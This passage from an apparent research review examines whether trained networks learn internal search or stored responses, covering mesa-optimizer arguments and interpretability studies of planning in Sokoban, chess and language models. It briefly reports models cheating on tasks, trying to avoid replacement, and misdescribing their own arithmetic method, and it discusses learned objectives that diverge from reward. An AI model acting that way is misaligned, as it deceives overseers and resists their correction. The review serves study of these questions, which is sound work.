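An agent that can't see everything needs to keep some record of the past. Suppose two different histories end with the same observation. After the first, a yes bet has an 80% chance of winning, and after the second it has a 20% chance. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet yes with the same probability in each. Whatever that probability is, the agent's average shortfall over the two cases is 37.5% of the best achievable win rate. Nayebi generalizes this calculation to show that an agent with low regret can't often confuse histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

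Nayebi derives several further results from this one. If the tests fall into groups, such as tests about weather and tests about traffic, low overall regret implies that the agent's memory rarely makes such confusions within any group that comes up often enough. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but it is modularity in a weak sense, because a single memory that mixes the groups together satisfies the condition as long as it preserves the information for each group. Solving Wentworth's version of the agent structure problem would require showing that the agent has separate parts with narrow connections between them, which the proof doesn't do.

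If a hidden condition of the environment reverses the right bet, the agent's memory must keep track of that condition. Nayebi compares such persistent variables to emotions, which influence many decisions at once, but the theorem shows only that the memory must distinguish the conditions. He also shows that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must have equivalent memories if neither stores distinctions that the tests don't require, though real systems may store many of these.

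All these requirements depend on which tests the agent faces. An agent that only ever bets on rain doesn't have to remember anything about traffic. And if yes is almost always the right answer, an agent can have low regret by always betting yes, without remembering anything. Nayebi rules out this second case by assuming that a reasonable share of the tests have a clear answer of yes and a reasonable share have a clear answer of no.

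Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, studied an agent that is in one of several environments but isn't told which. They proved that if two environments require different actions at the same place, and the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, then its memory on reaching that place must tend to differ between the two.

They illustrated this with a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent has to reach either the upper or the lower end, but the up and down controls are swapped in half of the episodes. They trained one agent without memory, one that received its last few positions and actions, and two with recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step. They then used each agent's internal activity at the fork to try to predict whether the controls were swapped and what the agent's next position would be.

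| Agent | Reached the right end | Swap identified, first visit to fork | Swap identified, later visits | Wrong predictions of next position | Wrong predictions without using the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 48% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Recent positions and actions | 88% | 48% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent, positions only | 75% | 48% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent, positions and actions | 78% | 48% | 100% | 28% | 48% |

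Nothing in the corridor reveals whether the controls are swapped, so no agent could know on its first visit. After trying one arm and coming back, the agents with memory had almost always recorded whether the controls were swapped. The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it could have achieved by always choosing the same direction, because it learned contradictory lessons at the fork that kept it from settling on one.

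The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these agents. Getting the best possible score in each environment requires going the right way on the first visit, and an agent that came close to that score would already need different memories at that point. The experiment still illustrates the underlying idea that an agent has to remember whatever changes the right action.

Yamin and colleagues also proved that the probabilities of an action's results can be decoded from an agent's memory. The theorem assumes that the memory is good enough to predict the agent's prospects on a set of goals chosen so that those prospects are themselves predictions about the next state. Most of the conclusion is therefore already in the assumption, though the experiment shows that such information can be present in practice.

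### A model the agent need not consult

Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. A network's policy depends on its internal activity, so a network that meets their assumptions must contain this information somewhere. But the information could be scattered across the network in a form that no part of the network uses as a model.

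The number game shows how large this gap is. If we drop the limit of ten turns, the game meets all the assumptions about the environment. Suppose a program picks each operation from a table that lists the right one for every number, every goal up to some depth and every stage of progress towards it. With the right either-or questions, we could discover from this program that the fourth operation takes 23 to 70, just as we could from a tree search that accepts any goal. The theorem applies equally to both, but the table-based program only ever looks up one entry at a time. The facts about the four operations exist as a pattern across the table's entries, and the program never uses that pattern.

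Such a table would be enormous, since there are more than 2²⁴⁰⁰ goals even at depth 3 with only two alternatives. Whether limited memory would force a system to search instead is a separate question. But the proof by Richens and colleagues doesn't need competence at every goal, only at about n goals for each transition, and the number game has 40,000 combinations of a starting number, an operation and a possible result. A table that covered only the goals used in the proof would be far smaller and would still reveal the complete rules of the game.

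Richens and colleagues remark that learning a small set of simple tasks can provide enough knowledge to generalize, in principle, to any task. For the smaller table, "in principle" means that somebody else could extract the rules and plan with them. The table itself would provide no action for a goal it doesn't list.

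## When selection favours search over stored responses

A search and a large enough table of answers can produce the same competent behaviour. The table takes up memory and the search takes time, so whether a selection process produces one or the other should depend partly on how much it penalises the use of each resource.

### Memory and running time

As an invented example, suppose storing a response takes 10 bits per situation, while a search program takes 100,000 bits, including the world model it needs to predict the effects of its actions. For 1,000 situations, a table of stored responses is a tenth as long as the search program. At 10,000 situations the two are equally long, and beyond that the search program is shorter, because its length doesn't depend on the number of situations.

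But the search program has to compute its response every time. Suppose we count each search as 2 bits of storage and each lookup as zero, and each situation comes up r times. For n situations, the table totals 10n bits and the search program totals 100,000 + 2rn bits. If r is below 5, the search program has the smaller total once n exceeds 100,000/(10 − 2r).

| Times each situation comes up | Search is cheaper beyond |
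|---|---|
| 1 | 12,500 situations |
| 3 | 25,000 situations |
| 4 | 50,000 situations |
| 5 or more | Never |

With five or more repetitions, searching each time uses at least as many resources as storing the answer. People likewise memorize their regular route to work but plan a one-time trip to a wedding.

The threshold moves differently if the process penalizes slow decisions instead of total computation. A single penalty worth 50,000 bits raises it from 10,000 situations to 15,000, and the process still favours search above that number. A strict deadline rules out any search that takes too long, however short its program.

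A program between these two extremes can need fewer bits than either. Suppose 30,000 bits of rules of thumb give the right response in 95% of n situations, and the program stores each exception in 20 bits, since it has to identify the situation as well as the response. The total is 30,000 + n bits. If running time isn't counted, this program has the lowest total of the three from about 3,300 situations up to 70,000. If each situation comes up once and each search adds 2 bits to the total, this program always needs fewer bits than searching. This advantage depends on how regular the situations are. If the rules worked only half the time, the total with exceptions would be 30,000 + 10n bits, which is always more than the plain table needs.

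Storing some of the values is another compromise. In the number game, a program could store the 100 final scores and the 100 values that apply after the fifth turn. It would search to the halfway point on each of the first five turns and to the end on each later turn. It would play perfectly with 200 stored numbers instead of the value table's 1,100, and examine at most 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences on any turn, whereas the tree search examines over a million on the first turn.

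### Conditions for a learned search

Hubinger and colleagues asked when training is likely to produce a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that performs optimization internally. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a mesa-optimizer for it. Chess and Go have far more varied positions, and the best programs for them in 2019 combined learned rules of thumb with a hand-written tree search.

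They measured optimization in bits, where each bit cuts the set of remaining candidates in half. Training can spend its bits on tuning responses directly or on building a program that does some optimizing of its own when it runs. Suppose training supplies P bits in all, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy. If it costs training f(x) bits to build a program that applies x bits at run time, each kind of situation receives

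(P − f(x))/N + x

bits of optimization. Training has to divide its tuning among all N kinds, while the program can devote its whole effort to the situation it is in.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², which are again invented values. The best x is then N/2 until x reaches 100, where building the search uses the whole budget.

| Kinds of situation | Best x | Training bits spent on the search | Bits per situation | Bits per situation without search |
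|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

The search is barely worth building for ten kinds of situation, but for a thousand it provides nearly all the achievable performance. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its most doubtful assumption is that tuning for one kind of situation never helps with another. Rules of thumb are useful because they carry over between situations, so the model overstates the advantage of search when situations have much in common. It also leaves out the computation needed to run the search, though Hubinger and colleagues note that limited computing power would cap x.

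They considered several other features of the task and the training method:

| Feature | Effect on internal search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure for short programs | More likely | A search can be shorter than the policy it produces |
| Charge for running time | Less likely | Training can work out useful rules in advance |
| Memory carried between steps | More likely | A long computation can continue from one step to the next |
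| People in the environment or the data | More likely | Machinery for predicting people who plan can also be used to plan |
| A separate stored response for every input | Impossible | The system can only look things up |

Pressure for short programs could produce search even without varied tasks. If the route through a maze is long enough, a list of its turns takes more space than a program that can solve any maze. Training that strongly favoured short programs might therefore find the general solver, even if it used only that one maze.

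Selection also has to reach a search algorithm through small improvements, but a partly built one may be useless until most of its parts are in place. Larger networks can express more algorithms, so they may offer more paths to a working search.

### The case for general-purpose search

Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, argued that people and good algorithms search by narrowing their options one constraint at a time. They don't list complete plans and score each one, as search is usually pictured, which would take far too much computation. For example, someone with a full calendar who needs groceries first looks for a free hour, because time is the scarcest resource. The choice of shop can wait, because there are shops everywhere. The need to get frozen food home then narrows the choice to times just before going home.

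Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that accepts a wide range of problems and returns a good plan for each. Such a process can also solve its own subproblems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it can search for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. One search procedure that accepts any goal can therefore replace many specialized ones, and Wentworth expected training to favour it for that reason.

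Efficient search needs rules of thumb, and Wentworth argues that a general method can generate them, so a system need not learn them separately for every task. One such method is to ignore some of the constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. In a maze without walls, the shortest path is a straight line, so straight-line distance helps choose which corridor to try first in the real maze. The same guide works for many destinations, and "find the time first" helps with almost anything a busy person wants to do. A system can therefore reuse what it learned about its environment when its goal changes.

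One commenter added that agents often face problems for which they can't have memorized a response. If failure is fatal, selection directly favours agents that can solve new problems, however long their programs are. Wentworth agreed that this was an important omission. This argument is probably the best of the group because it doesn't depend on how training favours some programs over others, though it assumes that new problems differ from old ones in ways that learned rules can't handle.

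It is somewhat unclear what these arguments would establish, because writers define "search" differently. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, used the word for a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best, and considered a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. He would not apply it to a method that solves a system of equations directly, without considering any wrong answers. Wentworth defines search by the range of problems a process can solve, however it solves them. A general planner might therefore fit Wentworth's definition and perform little internal optimization in the sense used here, which requires candidates and a criterion for choosing among them. *Searching for Search* argues that people who study the question don't yet know what search is.

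### The case for learned responses

Vendrov's main objection is that the argument from short programs leaves out how much computation a program needs. Programmers have good reason to prefer short programs, because their time is expensive and the computer's is often cheap. But when people train a neural network, they fix the amount of computation in advance, for example at no more than 50 sequential steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Training then favours the network that makes the best use of that computation. Calculations spent on rejecting bad plans can't be used to recognise good ones, so the resulting network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb.

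Vendrov made exceptions for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes, where search may be the only good use of the budget. He also didn't rule out other goal-directed mechanisms. A thermostat, for example, represents a desired temperature and acts on the difference from the actual one, but it doesn't compare possible actions. After Wentworth replied, Vendrov wrote that he had moved substantially towards expecting learned search, despite the computation it requires, because general methods for generating rules of thumb exist.

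In machine learning, a system that learns to go straight from a problem to a solution uses *amortized* optimization, so called because a large amount of computation during training reduces the computation needed for each later answer. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, contrasts this with direct optimization, which works on each problem as it comes up. With enough computing power, a tree search can play excellent chess from the rules alone, whereas an amortized player has to learn from millions of games. The amortized player answers quickly, but its skill in unfamiliar positions depends on how well its training generalizes.

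The post predicts that advanced AI will combine search with stored responses, as people do and as game-playing programs such as AlphaGo already did. In those programs, one learned function suggests promising moves and another estimates how good a position is, so the search can skip most branches and stop early on the rest. Like storing the halfway values in the number game, this uses stored information to reduce search, but the learned estimates can be wrong.

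In March 2026, *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* applied similar reasoning to language models. In 2019, its author would have predicted that systems as capable as those of early 2026 would relentlessly optimize for their goals, and was surprised that they didn't appear to. The author's explanation is that a model contains an enormous number of small, shallow procedures that it can combine, and little general search. As evidence, the author observed that models facing a hard problem often try one strategy after another, and seldom use the details of a failure to make a new plan.

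Several commenters doubted that a system built from shallow parts must itself be shallow. A language model writes its reasoning one piece of text at a time, and each piece becomes input for the next. It can also use internal results from earlier positions, so the text isn't its only short-term memory. One commenter remarked that human thoughts also come from fairly crude mechanisms and achieve a great deal together. The post's author acknowledged that long written reasoning allows far more sequential computation and might make the whole theory irrelevant. A model could write down three plans, assess each, and choose one. The system as a whole would then be doing internal optimization, even if no single pass through the network compared the plans.

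*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) claims that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's, which experiments could check. The paper's example is chess with altered rules. A tree search would need only the new rules, but a player that relied on stored responses would find many of them wrong. The prediction is only as precise as the definition of "similar", since a model that solves a new problem by combining familiar steps could count either for or against the theory.

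### Counting possible programs

Wentworth also gave a counting argument for search. If a policy needs fewer of a network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more of them can take any value without changing the policy. More settings of the network then produce that policy, so training is more likely to find one.

In the earlier invented example, a table covering 10,100 situations takes 101,000 bits, which is 1,000 more than the search program. If each bit that has to be fixed halves the number of suitable settings, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many settings produce the search program as produce the table. With 9,900 situations, the table is 1,000 bits shorter than the search program and has the same advantage. The argument therefore favours search only if search is shorter than every alternative that performs as well, including the rules of thumb.

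Vendrov doubted that training favours short programs at all. A common training method penalizes the sum of the squared weights, the parameters that multiply a network's signals. Suppose 100 inputs carry the same signal and the network has to multiply that signal by 10. It can use one input with a weight of 10, for a penalty of 100, or all 100 inputs with weights of 0.1, for a penalty of 1. The penalty favours using all 100, although that solution is no shorter to describe.

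He added that if training did find short programs, people should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in 2022 they managed only a factor of about 2 before performance fell sharply. Another researcher, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that having half the parameters free would already be a lot. Bushnaq also had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov said this equivalence would matter a great deal to his view.

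Even a correct count would not show what training produces, because training follows a path from a particular starting point rather than drawing at random from all the networks that perform well.

### Whether the smallest circuit can search

The question is cleaner if we set training aside and consider only the smallest program that solves a problem. Hubinger and colleagues considered Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates without loops. Each gate works only once, so the number of gates reflects both stored answers and computation. They conjectured that neither a circuit with the fewest possible gates nor one with the fewest gates in sequence can be a mesa-optimizer. The intuition is that building in the result of a search would take fewer gates than running the search.

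A table of stored responses works well when there are few possible inputs. For inputs of n bits, however, a complete table needs up to 2ⁿ entries. We can turn a search that takes t steps into a circuit of roughly t² gates, so a search of 1,000 steps needs about a million gates. A table for 20-bit inputs has about a million entries, but one for 30-bit inputs has more than a billion. The search stays smaller than the table only if its running time grows slowly as inputs get longer. If the time doubles with every extra bit, the circuit for the search is no smaller than the table. Some direct method may also be smaller than both.

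Hubinger later gave a conditional argument that small circuits can contain a search and behave badly because of it. He considers a set of tasks, such as classifying images from examples supplied with each task, and assumes that the smallest circuit to reach a certain average score on the set works by searching for a good policy and then running it. He then combines the tasks into a single task that begins by picking one of them at random. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score on the set, so the same circuit is the smallest to reach the required score on both. If its search finds a policy that misbehaves on one of the original tasks, the smallest circuit for the combined task also misbehaves.

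The proof is valid, but it assumes that search is the smallest solution for some set of tasks, and most of the disagreement was about that assumption. Vendrov rejected it for modern tasks and networks. Another critic asked why the smallest or fastest solution would learn a policy when it could have the policy built in. Hubinger replied that building it in becomes impractical when there are enough different tasks. For a large collection of bowl-shaped functions, for example, it is hard to see how looking up each function's lowest point could beat a procedure that starts anywhere and moves downhill. The critic agreed about infinite collections but still expected good rules of thumb to beat search on most structured problems.

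Neither side has shown which realistic tasks meet the assumption. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, adjusts a network whose size and number of steps are already fixed, rather than minimizing the size of the circuit.

### Planning and habit in prey

Animals face a similar trade-off, because thinking takes time and a brain uses energy. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated this trade-off for prey crossing a grid of 15 × 15 cells. The prey needed at least 14 moves to reach safety. The predator moved one and a half times as fast on average, chasing the prey three-quarters of the time and moving at random otherwise.

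Planning prey reconsidered their options before every move by simulating up to 5,000 possible future states, using a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator. Habitual prey picked a complete path that had worked for the best planners and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did. They more often chose paths that had worked well for them.

In open water, habit did about as well as planning whether prey could see one cell ahead or as many as five. For the land environments, Mugan and MacIver generated 20 landscapes at each of ten levels of clutter and let the prey see as far as obstacles allowed.

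| Share of cells blocked (approximate) | Planning compared with habit |
|---|---|
| 0–5% | No significant difference |
| 8–15% | Significantly better survival with planning |
| 19–32% | No significant difference |

In open landscapes, prey survived by keeping to the edges, which they could do by following a stored path. Very cluttered landscapes offered few routes and little visibility. Where open ground separated patches of cover, prey had several ways to escape, and the best one depended on where the predator went. Planning gave prey an advantage there, but only if they could see far enough. In the landscapes with the most varied escape routes, planners that could see at most five cells ahead survived no more often than habitual prey with unrestricted sight.

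Mugan and MacIver also tested hybrid prey that followed habit in poorly connected areas and planned when they entered well-connected ones, where they had more routes and were more exposed. In complex landscapes, their survival rate did not differ significantly from that of prey that planned all the time. This is the study's clearest support for intermediate solutions, since most of the benefit of planning came from planning in well-connected areas.

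Planning took a lot of computation. With four possible moves at each step, looking six steps ahead can mean considering 4⁶ = 4,096 states, so even the best planners saw less than halfway to safety. Each of Mugan and MacIver's 250,000 trials on land took about two hours of computing, and they don't think real animals could plan this way. They suggest that animals may plan in terms of subgoals, much like Wentworth's shopper. The computation required might also explain why there is less evidence of planning in reptiles, although many live on land and see well. Relative to body size, warm-blooded animals have brains 10 to 40 times as heavy as those of reptiles, and warmth makes those brains faster.

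The simulations compare planning with a particularly rigid kind of habit, following a stored path, but prey could instead store a move for each combination of its own position and the predator's. On an open grid where prey and predator can always see each other, there are at most 225 × 224 = 50,400 such combinations, and a table could hold the best of four moves for each in about 100,000 bits. Prey with such a table would react to the predator without planning. If the predator could hide, the table would have to be enormously larger, because the best move would depend on everything the prey had seen. A new landscape would also require a new table. The results therefore show that flexible behaviour helps on patchy ground, and planning is one way to achieve it.

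Animal experiments can make memorized routes less useful. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) had mice run to visible goals in complex mazes, with a new random start and goal on every trial. They designed the mazes to distinguish route planning from habit and from simply heading toward the goal.

Evidence from animals may not carry over to neural networks, because evolution and training search in different ways. Evolution changes genes, which shape the brain only indirectly, so it may favour compact recipes such as a general method of planning. Training adjusts each weight directly, so it lacks this pressure towards compactness. A commenter on the 2026 post about shallow circuits suggested a further difference. Selection acts on a mutation's effects over a whole lifetime, so every use of a general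 ability counts towards its success, whereas training improves a network's response to one batch of examples at a time, which may favour narrower solutions.

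## Search and planning found inside trained networks

Researchers have examined the internal activity of trained networks to find out whether they search, since the arguments about when training favours search don't settle this for any particular network. Most of the networks studied solve puzzles or play board games.

To show that a network searches, researchers need evidence that it represents possible future actions and evaluates them, and that the result affects what it does. A common tool is a *probe*, a small program trained to predict something, such as a later move, from the network's activity. A successful probe shows only that the activity contains the information, not that the network uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes this distinction for language models that write rhyming couplets. If a probe can predict the coming rhyme unusually well from the activity at one point, that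 activity is compatible with planning. To show that the model uses that activity to choose its rhyme, researchers have to replace it with activity from a couplet with another rhyme and see whether the model's rhyme changes.

A network that looks ahead along one line of play isn't necessarily searching, because it may never compare that line with another. A model can also search in its written reasoning without any search inside the network.

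### A puzzle network with no built-in planner

The clearest case of internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban from rewards alone, without giving it the rules or a planning procedure. Its memory was laid out like the game's grid, and it updated that memory three times before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels, while none of the three other designs with built-in planning solved more than 84%.

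Guez and colleagues judged whether a network was planning by its behaviour. When they made it wait before its first move on harder levels, its performance improved by about 5%, as we would expect if it used the time to plan. The network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. A larger version solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes, while a conventional tree search guided by a small network solved 94% but took ten hours.

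Mechanisms other than planning might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe took only 32 numbers as input, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead of the network's activity.

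The predictions form routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Bush and colleagues observed that these routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and that the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the network had to wait five steps, the routes became better predictions of what it later did.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activity so that it represented the long route as its plan. The network took the long route in 90–99% of levels for edits to the player's path and 56–81% for edits to a box's path, depending on the layer edited. Similar edits based on untrained probes worked at most 34% of the time. This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them was weaker, consisting mainly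 of examples.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of this design. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number on a square means that the player or a box will move from there in a certain direction. The network builds its plan in roughly four steps:

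1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets.
2. Connections between neighbouring squares extend these pieces. For example, a high number for "push right" on one square raises the number for "push right" on the next. Weaker connections allow turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another can develop.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

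Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels carried over from one step to the next, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. When they removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. They also strengthened the connections that extend paths by a factor of 1.4, which let the network solve a 40 × 40 level although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

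Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and it seems to meet this report's definition of internal optimization. It generates candidate routes, discards those that fail, and chooses among the rest based on a strength it represents for each.

This strength doesn't quite match the training reward. The player loses 0.1 points per step, so shorter routes earn more reward, but a route's strength doesn't depend on its length. The network still usually picks shorter routes because they connect sooner. If both ends of a route grow by one square per update, a six-square route connects after three updates and a ten-square route after five, by which time the shorter route may have suppressed the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this quirk to make the network take the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a learned criterion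 can agree with the reward in ordinary cases and differ from it in others.

The network's search is also much narrower than the general-purpose search that Wentworth expected. Its goal is built into how paths start at boxes and targets, so we can't simply give it a new goal, as we could with the tree search in the number game. It lacks the separate world model and planner that he wanted a theorem to establish, because the same connections both encode how boxes move and extend the plans.

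### Strong chess without a tree search

Chess programs traditionally search through many sequences of moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without this search. They used Stockfish, a chess program that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million games. This would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the estimates.

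The network plays whichever move has the highest predicted chance of winning, so it resembles the value table in the number game. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of a set of test puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it must have learned something that carries over to new positions.

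A tournament between programs shows how much explicit search still adds. These ratings are not comparable with the one against people.

| Program | Rating without tree search | Rating with tree search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | – | 2935 |

A gap of 440 points, as between the two versions of Leela, means that the stronger player should score about 93% of the points.

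Unusual chess variants are a harder test for a network that relies on what it learned from ordinary games. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) examined a network trained to imitate moves. It followed the rules even in very strange positions, but only partly adapted its strategy to Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, and Horde, in which one side has far more pawns than usual. Programs that search had a clear advantage in these variants. Against people on Lichess, however, the network was nearly as good at Chess960 as at standard chess. Unfamiliar positions therefore hurt the network more than they hurt search programs, but apparently not much more than they hurt people. The test resembles the one with altered rules in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, which used a language model.

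### Looking ahead in a single pass

A network that plays a game without tree search might still have learned to look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this in the part of Leela that proposes moves. This part takes a position and assigns a probability to every legal move in one pass through 15 layers. It has a Lichess rating above 2600 even without Leela's usual tree search.

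Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. Each puzzle had a single best line that included at least a move by the player, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move. The network keeps separate activity for each square of the board, so they could replace the activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered position. The square where the player's next move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activity in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the squares directly involved in the first move or the alteration, the most influential other square typically had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

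They also found a connection that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting the strength of this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million such numbers, would lower a 50% probability of the correct first move to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the player's later move 92% of the time, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

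This is good evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions, but Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles with two promising lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the other, as expected if it considers both. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh in a line, counting both players' moves, though these traces were faint and depended strongly on the kind of position. The results make internal search more likely, but they don't show how the network weighs one line against another.

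Leela's network can also find a move by looking ahead and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output did not. The look-ahead mechanism worked normally in these positions. Most of the correct lines involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. The researchers traced this to the late layers, which increasingly favour safe play. When they edited the network's activity so that the opponent's threats counted for less, the network solved 72% of these puzzles.

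The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes. Leela's network is trained to match the results of a tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move. A search inside a network therefore doesn't guarantee that the network acts on the search's result. It doesn't guarantee coherence either. A second output of the network estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of these puzzles that estimate was higher for the correct move than for the move the network chose.

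### Rhymes planned in advance

Researchers at Anthropic guessed that the company's language model Claude wrote rhyming verse word by word, without much forethought. In one example, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and Claude added a second line about hunger that ended in "a starving rabbit".

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned the rhyme in a poem before it began writing the second line. Activity representing "rabbit" was already present at that point, and it made a comparison, such as "like a", more likely in the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model chose wording that led to "habit" instead. They then inserted activity for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing second lines for 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the inserted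 word.

The model therefore represents a future word and uses it to choose earlier ones. The experiments are clearer evidence of planning than of search, because a target word can shape a sentence without the model comparing complete sentences. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both available as candidates, but the experiments don't show that the model evaluated the lines they would lead to.

Later work separates such planning into *forward planning*, in which the model represents its target before reaching it, and *backward planning*, in which it chooses the words in between to suit the target. For example, a model that is going to answer "elephant" should write "an" before it, not "a". *What's the plan?* (2026) requires both parts for implicit planning and reports evidence of it across 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

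*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only forward planning when Qwen-3 models wrote couplets. In the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, changing the activity that represents the rhyme changed the last word. To test whether this edit also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, the researchers kept those words, removed the edit, and let the model finish the line. The model returned to its original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so in those cases the preceding words were not enough to make it use the new one. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the test used only couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly. Still, a model that has picked a rhyme may do little to fit the earlier words to it.

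### Lookup tables made of shallow circuits

The Anthropic researchers also found stored answers inside the same model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. A second group works like an entry in an addition table, responding to last digits of 6 and 9 and producing a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. The model also uses this second group in tables of astronomical measurements and in working out a journal's year of publication. When the model was asked how it had found the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, which is not what the researchers saw inside it.

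These results fit the picture in *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* fairly well. The post also cites models' misbehavior as evidence. When models cheat on tasks or try to avoid replacement, they seem to be trying one more strategy rather than following a larger plan, and they don't carefully hide what they did.

The post's author concluded that if a model is a large but finite collection of shallow procedures, developers could in principle find the harmful ones and weaken or delete them. The author guessed that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion such procedures. A commenter objected that shallow parts can be combined into almost any program, just as logic gates can, so the procedures might behave well only in familiar situations. The Sokoban network supports this objection. Each of its connections does little more than pass a number to a nearby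 square, but the network develops and compares routes by applying them repeatedly, so someone who inspected the connections one at a time could easily miss the search.

The author doubts that language models search in this way mainly because they have to carry their reasoning forward one word at a time. The author compared a model to a row of copies of the same person, each of whom hears everything said so far, thinks for about a second, and adds one word. A word carries only about 10 bits, which seems too little for a complicated search. But the model can also use its internal results from earlier positions. For example, the planned rhyme influences the line long before the model writes the rhyming word. This second channel is limited because each result can feed only into later layers, and a model has around a hundred of them. Written text doesn't have this limit because the model processes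 it again from the first layer.

The evidence favours the view that language models combine many stored procedures with some short-range planning. Nobody in this debate produced evidence of planning within a single pass through a language model that was as clear as the competing routes in the Sokoban network.

### Search written out in words

Reasoning models write at length before they answer. They can write out a move and the reply to it, then go back and try another move, so the text can contain a search too long for a single forward pass. That search may not determine the answer.

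In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how language models plan in a two-player game where the goal is to get four pieces in a row on a 4 × 9 board. They held a tournament between 27 models and analysed the 14 whose full reasoning they could read. They used another model, GPT-5, to convert 9,696 reasoning traces into trees of the moves considered.

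Models that considered more moves won more often. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, also did better at a higher reasoning effort, which led it to search more. But the models looked only 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves, whereas earlier research had estimated 4 to 6 for people. Once Chen and colleagues controlled for the number of first moves considered, looking deeper didn't predict more wins.

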